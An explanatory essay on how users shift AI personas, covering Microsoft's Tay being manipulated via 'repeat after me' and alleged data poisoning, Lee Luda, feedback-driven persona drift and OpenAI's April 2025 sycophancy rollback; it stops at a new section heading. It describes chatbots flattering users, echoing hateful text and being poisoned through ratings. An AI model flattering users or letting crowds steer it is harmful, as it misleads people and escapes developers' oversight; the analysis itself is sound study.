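# Character drift and responsibility when users collectively shape an AI persona

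## How a crowd of users can change an AI persona

An AI persona is the consistent character, tone and values that an AI system shows its users. The company that develops the system designs the persona, but users can change it too, often without knowing it. If one user coaxes a polite chatbot into insults, the chatbot is rude only to that user and only in that chat. But if a thousand users each give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's sharper answers, and the developer trains the next version on those ratings, the new version is ruder to everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

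All of these users pushed in the same direction, but their influence entered the system at different points. Where it entered matters a great deal because of how a persona is formed.

### Where a persona comes from

Developers build a persona in layers. The first is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict how a text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting the next post in a forum argument requires some grasp of the people arguing, so the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author who can write many characters.

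Post-training then selects and refines one of those characters, the helpful assistant that users meet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model answer more prompts, scores the answers using reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant's manner depends on which signals the company chooses and how much weight it gives each one.

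Post-training probably mostly strengthens or weakens traits a model already has. Persona vectors are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns extracted early in pre-training still steered the same traits in the finished model. Developers also lack fine control over the result. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's own attempts to shape its models' character "more of an art than a science".

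The two remaining layers are plain text. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. The conversation follows, with the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any outside text that the system has fetched. The model reads all this as one document. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the input for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger as the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history, joined end to end. The paper also reports that models strongly mimic the style of earlier turns, which is a large part of why one persistent user can talk a chatbot into rudeness.

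Training changes the model's weights, which are the same for every user of that version. A prompt or conversation changes only the model's input, and its effect ends when that text is removed.

### Five routes from users to the persona

Users can reach these layers by five routes.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations reused as training data | Chat logs | The model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses that version |
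| Ratings used as a reward signal | Thumbs, hearts and similar reactions | The model | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses that version, whether or not they rate |
| Public posts read by retrieval | Posts and web pages | The text the model reads before it answers | While the posts are findable and the system keeps fetching them | Anyone whose question triggers the search |
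| Characters written by users | A name, traits and instructions | The standing instructions for one character | While the character stays available | Everyone who chats with that character |
| Public imitation of requests that worked | A wording that other users copy | Many separate conversations, all in the same way | While the wording works | The people who copy it, and anyone who sees the output or appears in it |

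*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in May 2025, and concludes that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some offer no way to do so. A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, but very little about how much the chats influence the finished model.

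Meta's engineers have disclosed more about how they train their chat characters. They filter the logs for safety and privacy, thin out near-duplicates, and cap each character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones do not dominate what the model learns. Even so, the model can pick up unrewarded habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the answers before scoring them, so that emojis could earn no reward. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model picked up the habit from the conversations in its training prompts.

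Training text can also shift a persona even if it contains no chat. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that were trained on third-person stories about human characters and then took on those characters' traits when acting as assistants. Some of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger. Researchers chose these stories deliberately, so the result shows that reused text can change a persona but provides little evidence of how often ordinary chat logs do so.

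User ratings are the best-measured way for a crowd to change an AI persona. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used people's heart reactions to messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a second model to predict which answers would get one, and used its prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They then compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3.

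The persona also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data, since people tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8% as the weight increased, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said it turn after turn to people who had given no sign of leaving. Helpfulness scores fell. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. The persona became sweeter rather than ruder, but the mechanism was the same as in the example of the thousand users. A small minority of messages received hearts, and the resulting change in manner reached everyone whom Meta had assigned to that version.

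The political makeup of the users who rate a model's answers can change the opinions it expresses. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. The two models in each pair then chose different answers to 160 unseen survey questions between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of that gap may be training noise, since the team did not compare models trained on the same feedback, but the average difference went in the expected political direction in every run. The 90/10 split is a stress test, not an estimate of any real audience. In a smaller follow-up with one run per condition, drawing all the feedback from the general population cut the disagreement from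 31.9% to 3.8%. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed experimentally that even one ordinary user's votes can lastingly change a feedback-trained model for everyone.

Retrieval works much faster because it needs no training. The system fetches outside text, such as recent posts, and the model reads it before answering. In 2025, users asked Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname. According to the company's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and answered with a viral meme about itself. People's jokes about Grok had, in effect, become part of its persona. The effect can also end quickly. In another case that year, which Gold reported for CNN, xAI said that an update directing Grok to users' existing posts had been active for 16 hours.

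Creating characters is the only way users write the persona openly and at the developer's invitation. Meta lets people create and share characters, and trains its models to stay in character, counting departures from a character's instructions as errors. The rate of these errors fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions, so a creator's wording now has more influence over what strangers read. When someone creates a character, Meta's system rejects it if it fails a required safety rule and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers.

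On the social network X, people put requests to Grok in public posts and it replies in public, so anyone who sees a request get past the chatbot's usual limits can repeat it with a new target. In a private chat, nobody else would see the request. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. It is unclear how often users copy each other's requests, because the paper did not trace this. It did find that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, so if copying matters, it probably starts from the small number of exchanges that spread widely. Those exchanges may also reach Grok itself, since xAI gave it data from X both in training and in operation.

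### Drift, and the baseline it needs

Drift is a change in the persona away from its intended behaviour that the developer did not decide on. Intended behaviour is what the developer has said or written that the persona should do, for example in a published specification or a system prompt. Shared drift is drift that reaches users who did nothing to cause it, such as when a thousand thumbs-ups make a polite chatbot rude to other users. If one user coaxes the chatbot into insults within a single conversation, the drift is not shared.

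A persona can vary its behaviour without drifting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as having consistent values but not necessarily identical behaviour, just as a person may write formally at work and casually to friends. A chatbot that mocks a user's haircut on request may be behaving as intended. So may an innkeeper whom a user wrote to be grumpy, if the developer invited users to write characters. The innkeeper drifts when it breaks the developer's rules for characters, and that drift is shared when it reaches a visitor who only opened the chat. Imitation is harder to classify, because ten thousand people who copy a request produce ten thousand separate drifts, while someone who asks the same chatbot for a recipe still meets the intended persona.

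Judging whether a persona has drifted requires a baseline, and developers increasingly publish one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes the "constitutions" and "model specs" in which companies set out the values and behaviour they train for. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so an observer can call the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 drift rather than just a change of style. If a developer hasn't stated what behaviour it intends, an observer can show that a persona changed but not that it drifted.

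The baseline also excludes some changes that users hate. In July 2025 xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users accused the chatbot of tilting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). They may have been right, but the tilt was not drift, because the developer wrote the instruction and so made it part of the intended behaviour.

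One could object that this lets developers avoid responsibility too easily, since a company can keep its specification vague or rewrite it after the fact. Rewriting doesn't help if the company is held to the text in force when the change happened, but no definition solves the problem of vagueness. Still, a developer gains little by claiming that it chose a bad change, because it then can't share the blame with users.

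When a developer trains a model on user ratings, it is hard to say how much of the resulting persona the developer chose. Meta chose to use hearts as a signal and how much weight to give them. It did not choose the goodbyes, which its researchers treated as a fault, so those count as drift however the term is defined. It is less clear whether the cheerful tone was drift, since the team picked hearts partly because users tended to give them to encouraging and positive answers. Users contributed to this kind of drift by supplying the signal, and the company by letting it influence the model. A persona can also drift in a long conversation that nobody is trying to steer.

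### Whose responsibility is in question

The developer trains the model, writes the specification and sets the weight of each reward signal. After an update made its model flatter users, OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

The operating platform runs the service where people interact with the persona. It controls whether replies are public, which posts a search can reach, and whether a user's character stays online. The developer and the platform are often the same company, as with Meta's characters, but the two roles involve different decisions, and a company may do one well and the other badly.

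Some users organise to change what a persona says, as some did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Character authors also shape personas on purpose, though most only want an entertaining character, and they write for an audience they may never meet. Ordinary users mostly don't intend to change the persona. They chat and press a heart, and many have probably never considered that their chats might train the next model under the default settings that King and colleagues describe.

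In the training data, a heart reaction from an ordinary user looks the same as one from a manipulator. Telling them apart requires records of who voted, when and how often, which normally only the developer and the platform have.

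## Tay, the Twitter chatbot that users taught to abuse (2016)

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the manner of a young American woman. Within 16 hours Tay was praising Hitler and Microsoft had switched it off. Some of the people who provoked it swapped tips and screenshots on public message boards, so they are easier to identify than if they had submitted anonymous ratings. It is much harder to tell what they changed inside Tay, and a fair judgment of Microsoft depends partly on the answer.

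### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft gave its account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote two days after the launch. The company wanted Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and wondered whether the idea would work in a "radically different cultural environment". Lee says some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, but other counts are lower. Fortune (2016) reported 15 million on the day Tay launched, and *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives 20 million registered users. The counts may measure different things, but millions of people had chatted with XiaoIce, by all accounts without anything like what happened with Tay.

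Microsoft's engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Lee says that the team added a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay to make talking to it a positive experience. The team then chose Twitter to reach a larger group of users, because it expected Tay to improve through more conversation.

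Tay began with banter and lame jokes. A few hours in, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks, posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon called the moon landings a hoax and used expletives about Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets, but more kept coming. Tay signed off just after midnight on 24 March, according to eWeek.

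Tay posted over 96,000 tweets in that time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), which came out the same day. IEEE Spectrum later reported more than 95,000 in 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 on the account at the end of April, probably because Microsoft had deleted some by then. These figures include inoffensive tweets, and nobody seems to have published a count of the offensive ones.

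In the post, Lee apologised for the tweets and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Tay returned briefly on 30 March but got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself several times a second and filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft said it had put Tay back online by accident during testing. The company later replaced Tay with Zo, a chatbot that refused to discuss politics or religion and would leave the conversation if a user persisted.

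The tweets do not appear to have led to a lawsuit. The best-known legal complaint about Tay came from Taylor Swift's lawyers, who objected to the name in an e-mail to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to GeekWire.

### Repeating on command, and replies nobody dictated

Most retellings merge two different failures. Tay had a "repeat after me" function. When a user typed those words followed by a sentence, Tay posted the sentence under its own name. The Verge searched Tay's tweets at the time and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Zeus News carried the report. Users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, told each other how to use the function.

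Tay did not have to learn anything to repeat what users dictated. The repeat function worked as its programmers had built it to, and would have worked the same way in Tay's first minute online. Its use spread because people copied a request that worked, much as users of X now copy requests to Grok. The resulting tweets were public, so many people who had dictated nothing saw them, but echoing a slur for one user did not by itself change how Tay answered the next.

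Tay also posted offensive replies to users who had neither supplied the words nor asked for anything hateful. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to choose between the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and Tay replied with a crude remark about Swift and rape.

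A word filter would have caught some tweets of both kinds, but not the Gervais reply, which contains no rude words. Lee wrote of extensive filtering, whereas according to Fortune (2016), Microsoft apparently had no automated filter for racist labels and common expletives. Both could be true if the filters covered some topics and missed others.

### The evidence that Tay learned

Microsoft presented Tay as a learner. At launch, it said that the more people chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get. When the abuse began, the company said in an e-mailed statement quoted by Snopes (2016) that Tay was a machine learning project and that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

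Security researchers have since treated it as settled that users poisoned Tay's training data. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls Tay the canonical example of a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts a model by tampering with the data it trains on. Microsoft also helped to write a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, whose *Case Studies Page* says that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data and that users coordinated to poison them. The page cites only Lee's post, which doesn't say how Tay learned. However, Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its own experience with Tay for the catalogue, so the entry may rest on inside knowledge.

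On launch day, Fortune reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If Tay learned only in this way, what a troll taught it would have affected only its replies to that troll. Shared drift would have required Tay to reuse one person's words or habits with other people.

The best test of whether Tay learned from the abuse would be to ask it the same harmless questions before and after, or to trace a phrase from a troll's message into a reply to a stranger. Nobody outside Microsoft has published either. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university teaching case, describes a suggestive exchange in which a troll told Tay that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim as fact. But the order of the two tweets cannot show whether Tay had learned the claim, repeated it on request or just continued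 the conversation.

The Gervais reply may not have come from trolls, although IEEE Spectrum presents it as language that Tay had absorbed from them and then used unprompted. Neff and Nagy describe XiaoIce and Tay as systems that store recorded conversations, search them and rank possible answers. Such a system could produce a strange line about Hitler from material its developers had collected months earlier. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* attributes Tay's remarks about the Holocaust to word associations from the original training material and from input it received later, which leaves both possibilities open.

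| Possible source of an offensive tweet | Public evidence | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A user dictated it with "repeat after me" | Strong, because the command often appears just before the tweet | Microsoft, which built the function, and the user |
| Tay picked it up from users after launch | Microsoft's statements and its later catalogue, but no logs or tests | Microsoft and the users whose messages Tay reused |
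| It came from material gathered before launch | Consistent with some unprovoked replies, but Microsoft has not published the data | Microsoft |

Tay probably learned something from its users, since Microsoft built it to do so and later classified the incident as poisoning. But the public evidence does not show that this learning produced the worst tweets. In his post, Lee doesn't name the vulnerability, explain whether one user's messages could change replies to others, or estimate how many offensive tweets came from the echo function. Tay may have been largely repeating text that users dictated, even though the incident is famous as an example of users retraining a chatbot.

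### Earlier bots and earlier warnings

Automated accounts had embarrassed their owners in this way before. In November 2014 the New England Patriots, an American football team, used software to post pictures of team shirts bearing followers' Twitter names, and one of the names was a racist slur. In February 2015 Coca-Cola ran an account that turned people's tweets into cheerful pictures, until the website Gawker fed it lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Neither system learned from users, but like Tay's "repeat after me" feature, both published strangers' words under a company's name without anyone checking them first.

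For years before Tay, Cleverbot, a web chatbot by the programmer Rollo Carpenter, had answered people with lines that earlier visitors had typed, including rude ones. Microsoft itself had withdrawn a Santa Claus chatbot from its messaging service in 2007 after users found that it would bring up oral sex. Santa's remark came from a script, so users hadn't taught it anything, but the episode showed Microsoft that people would push a friendly bot to see what it said.

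Scholars had warned about learning software in particular. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) quote two of their own earlier papers. In 2008 they argued that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone else who deploys a learning agent share a duty to avoid harm, and that not knowing how the agent will behave is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that they would rather such agents be "boringly predictable". They also cite Google Photos, which labelled pictures of black people as gorillas in 2015. That is a poor precedent for Tay, because no crowd set out to teach the software the insult.

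Given these cases, Microsoft could very easily have foreseen the abuse through echoing. It could foresee abuse through learning only in general terms, because it could expect some people to try to teach Tay slurs but could not know how far they would get. XiaoIce's good record gave the company some reason for confidence, though less than it might seem. Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks where XiaoIce operated were less public than Twitter, and a prank is less tempting when few people will see it.

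### Lee Luda and the people who never knew they were teaching it

The public knows far more about how Lee Luda worked than about how Tay did, because a regulator investigated Luda, a South Korean chatbot that had similar problems five years later. The startup Scatter Lab released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, and about 750,000 people chatted with it within weeks. Men on web forums shared ways to draw it into sexual talk. Other users posted screenshots in which Luda said it hated lesbians or made hostile remarks about other minorities. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

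Luda's hostile remarks were most likely lines that real people had once typed to a friend or partner, not something it picked up from the forum users. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had developed Luda with about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Around 600,000 people had given the company these private chats through its earlier apps, one of which analysed conversations between couples. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

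In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, partly for using the chats without proper consent. Some people whose messages it had used also sued, and in 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to compensate a number of them. Both decisions concerned privacy, not what Luda had said to its users.

It would be absurd to blame those people for Luda's insults, even though they supplied its words far more literally than most of Tay's critics could show that the trolls supplied Tay's. Those people were talking in private and had no idea that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. Someone's responsibility for a persona's behaviour therefore depends not only on whether they caused it, but also on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have prevented.

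### The argument over blame

Microsoft's critics agreed that trolls had attacked Tay but still held the company responsible. Quinn wrote that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. The design researcher Caroline Sinders argued that a bot people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, and that releasing one on a platform with Twitter's history of harassment was a large oversight. The computer scientist Bryson (2016) was milder in *Bot authoring is not tool building*. Bryson thought that Microsoft should have known better, since the state of the art was already higher, but gave it credit for taking responsibility for the mistake. Another bot author, Tony Veale, had just told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots didn't understand agency.

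Lee's apology is narrower than it first sounds. Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which means it accepted blame for failing to foresee the attack but still held the attackers responsible for the harm itself.

Much of the press blamed Twitter users for Tay's behaviour. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories in English and Spanish. Of these, 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third portrayed Tay as the victim, describing it as a human being or a "baby robot", while only 12% mentioned harm to the women and minorities Tay had insulted. The sample is small and favours outlets that Spanish readers use, so the percentages may not hold for coverage elsewhere.

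Philosophers and social scientists have three well-known ideas about how responsibility gets lost in cases like this. The oldest is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each official by what that person did and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

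Many hands contributed to Tay's failure, both inside and outside Microsoft. Someone at the company wrote the echo function, others tested Tay without catching the danger, and managers approved the launch on Twitter. Outside the company, one person posted the call on 4chan and many others typed the slurs. Thompson's method works well for the outsiders, because each of them did something identifiable. It cannot be applied to individuals inside Microsoft, because the company never said who knew about the echo function or who signed off on it. The public can therefore hold the company responsible, but not particular employees.

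Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after release follows rules that its maker did not write and cannot predict. Blaming the maker would then be unjust, and nobody else can take the blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

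There is no responsibility gap for the echoed tweets, because repeating a sentence on command is highly predictable behavior. A gap could arise only for what Tay learned. Even there, Miller and colleagues have a good reply, which they sum up as "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Microsoft knew it could not predict each tweet, and it had full control over the decision to connect Tay to Twitter anyway. Matthias's argument works better for harms that no one had reason to expect even in general terms, but there was reason to expect racist abuse on Twitter in 2016.

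In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had suddenly handed control to the pilots, and much of the criticism afterward fell on them.

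This idea fits the 4chan users poorly, because they were not operators struggling with a confusing machine and they got the result they wanted. It fits the ordinary users better. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found that one common reaction was to treat Tay as a victim and a mirror of human nature. People blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity at large. Most people in those groups had done nothing to Tay, and blaming all of them takes attention away from both the organised attackers and the company.

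Neff and Nagy don't assign blame to any one party. They use the term "symbiotic agency" to describe how people and software act through each other, and they argue that Tay's outbursts depended on Microsoft's design, Twitter's culture and the users' idea of what a chatbot was for. Their best evidence is the comparison with XiaoIce, which shows that similar technology produced a popular companion in one setting and a racist chatbot in another. This account of why Tay failed is convincing, and it explains why a good record in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another. It is incomplete as an account of blame, because Microsoft chose the design and the setting while users chose only what to type, and the concept doesn't establish how much that difference should matter.

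Miller and colleagues hold that anyone who releases learning software to the public has an extra burden of care, because its developers cannot understand it as well as they understand ordinary code. They ask for a controlled environment in which the software does its first learning, review boards like those that approve university experiments on people, openness about what the developers do not know, and more testing and safeguards than other software gets. They also think Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely enough in its first 24 hours to keep the public from seeing any of the abuse. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way of knowing whether they had succeeded.

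At 100 tweets a minute, ten people who each read one tweet every six seconds could have checked them all by hand, on average. Peak hours would have needed more staff, and Tay would have answered more slowly. Microsoft could also have let in fewer users at first. The paper is weaker where it assumes that learning caused the trouble. If much of the abuse came from the echo function, Microsoft failed to meet the ordinary standard for software, and critics can fault it without claiming a special duty for software that learns.

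### Does an organised attack excuse the developer?

The case for partly excusing Microsoft is that other people deliberately chose to do wrong and, unlike Tay, understood the slurs. Microsoft had tested its product, and Lee was right that no company can predict every misuse without some experience of real users. It also seems unfair to blame a careless company as much as the people who set out to abuse its chatbot.

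The last point is correct, but it concerns the kind of blame, not whether Microsoft deserves any. The attackers acted from malice or for fun at other people's expense, while Microsoft was at worst careless. Their guilt doesn't reduce any negligence on Microsoft's part, because blame isn't a fixed sum to be divided among everyone involved. A watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked is just as negligent if five burglars come as if one does.

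An attack does reduce a developer's responsibility if it succeeds despite reasonable precautions. If the 4chan users had stolen an engineer's password and rewritten Tay's code, Microsoft could fairly have said that it was a victim too, provided it had guarded its passwords properly. Instead, they sent messages to a chatbot that everyone was invited to message, and used a function that Microsoft had left switched on. Abuse of this sort was one of the main dangers that the filters and tests existed to prevent, so a developer can hardly use it as an excuse for having prepared badly.

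So in Tay's case the attack mainly added to the people responsible. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility, but that only Microsoft must account for what Tay did, because it designed the bot and chose where to put it. Users, they say, should answer for their own messages and not for Tay's. That seems right for someone who insulted Tay without knowing that it might reuse the insult, but too generous to someone who dictated a slur word for word, since Tay's tweet was then that person's message under another name. The attackers may even have broken the law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* argues that commands which poison a machine learning system very likely count as "damage" under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

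How far the attack excuses Microsoft also depends on where each tweet came from. The attack does not excuse replies that Tay drew from material Microsoft had gathered before the launch, which may include the remark about Taylor Swift. It would excuse the most if the attackers had found an obscure weakness in how Tay learned, one that a careful team could have missed. Lee may have been referring to such a weakness when he wrote of "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but only Microsoft has the logs that could confirm it. A company that relies on such an excuse should have to produce the evidence, and Microsoft has never done so.

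## The ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery (April 2025)

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users after OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. This time nobody had attacked it. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes one cause was a new way of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, users helped to change the persona by rating answers they liked.

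### From release to rollback

By OpenAI's account, it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. But the model had learned the flattery in training, so OpenAI had to replace it to remove the behavior completely. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

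About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and any of them could get flattering answers, even if they had never rated an answer. The shared drift was on a far larger scale than Tay's.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer one on 2 May. Willison, who had found the first post thin, compared the second to the report engineers write after an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

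### How one more reward can tip the balance

The reward signals that score ChatGPT's answers in training can conflict, so the result depends on how much weight each one has. OpenAI has not published these weights or the formula that combines the signals, but a weighted average shows the principle.

In an example with invented numbers, someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal, which stands for accuracy and real usefulness, but only 0.3 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.8 on ratings.

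| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 37.5% | 0.6125 | 0.6125 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If *w* is the share of the weight that ratings carry, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.375, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above that. Only the developer's weighting changes between rows of the table, while users' tastes stay the same.

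The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The invented example shows how this can happen if a developer adds new signals that each carry 15% of the weight and score the two answers as ratings do. With one or two of these signals, the candid answer still scores higher, but with three it scores lower, 0.575 to 0.635. OpenAI has not said that memory or fresher data entered training as reward signals, so the real interaction may have worked differently.

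It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The second post calls the thumbs data an "additional reward signal", which surprised Willison because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Yet the first post describes learning from thumbs as a normal part of shaping the model. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings differently, but neither post explains this.

A small lead in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. In the last row of the table, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If the model gave that answer 10% of the time before training, it would give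 it 23% of the time afterwards if β is 10, and 69% if β is 30.

The same formula shows when training does no harm. If a model almost never flatters, training has little flattery to amplify, and if candid answers earn more reward, harder training makes the model more candid. Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour each kind of answer, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40% of them.

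ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief may well prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater might not.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Other staff were studying how models mirror users and encourage emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

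The tests OpenAI did run looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

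The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had trained the update partly to earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings showed that the training had worked, not that the answers were better. Only a check that did not depend on users' immediate approval could have exposed the flaw, and the closest OpenAI had to one was the testers' impressions.

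The testers' vague doubts were a poor reason to overrule the data, and a developer that delayed every launch over such doubts would release very little. But the doubts could have prompted a few more days of testing. Even a simple sycophancy test would probably have caught the flattery, since the company recognised it within a weekend of ordinary use.

OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, deception or hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models before release, measure how well models follow its published specification, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction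 more weight and to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

The promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence addresses the April mistake most directly. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they rarely learn about cancelled launches. OpenAI does not promise in either post to stop training on ratings or to disclose how much weight it gives them.

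### What experiments on user feedback had found

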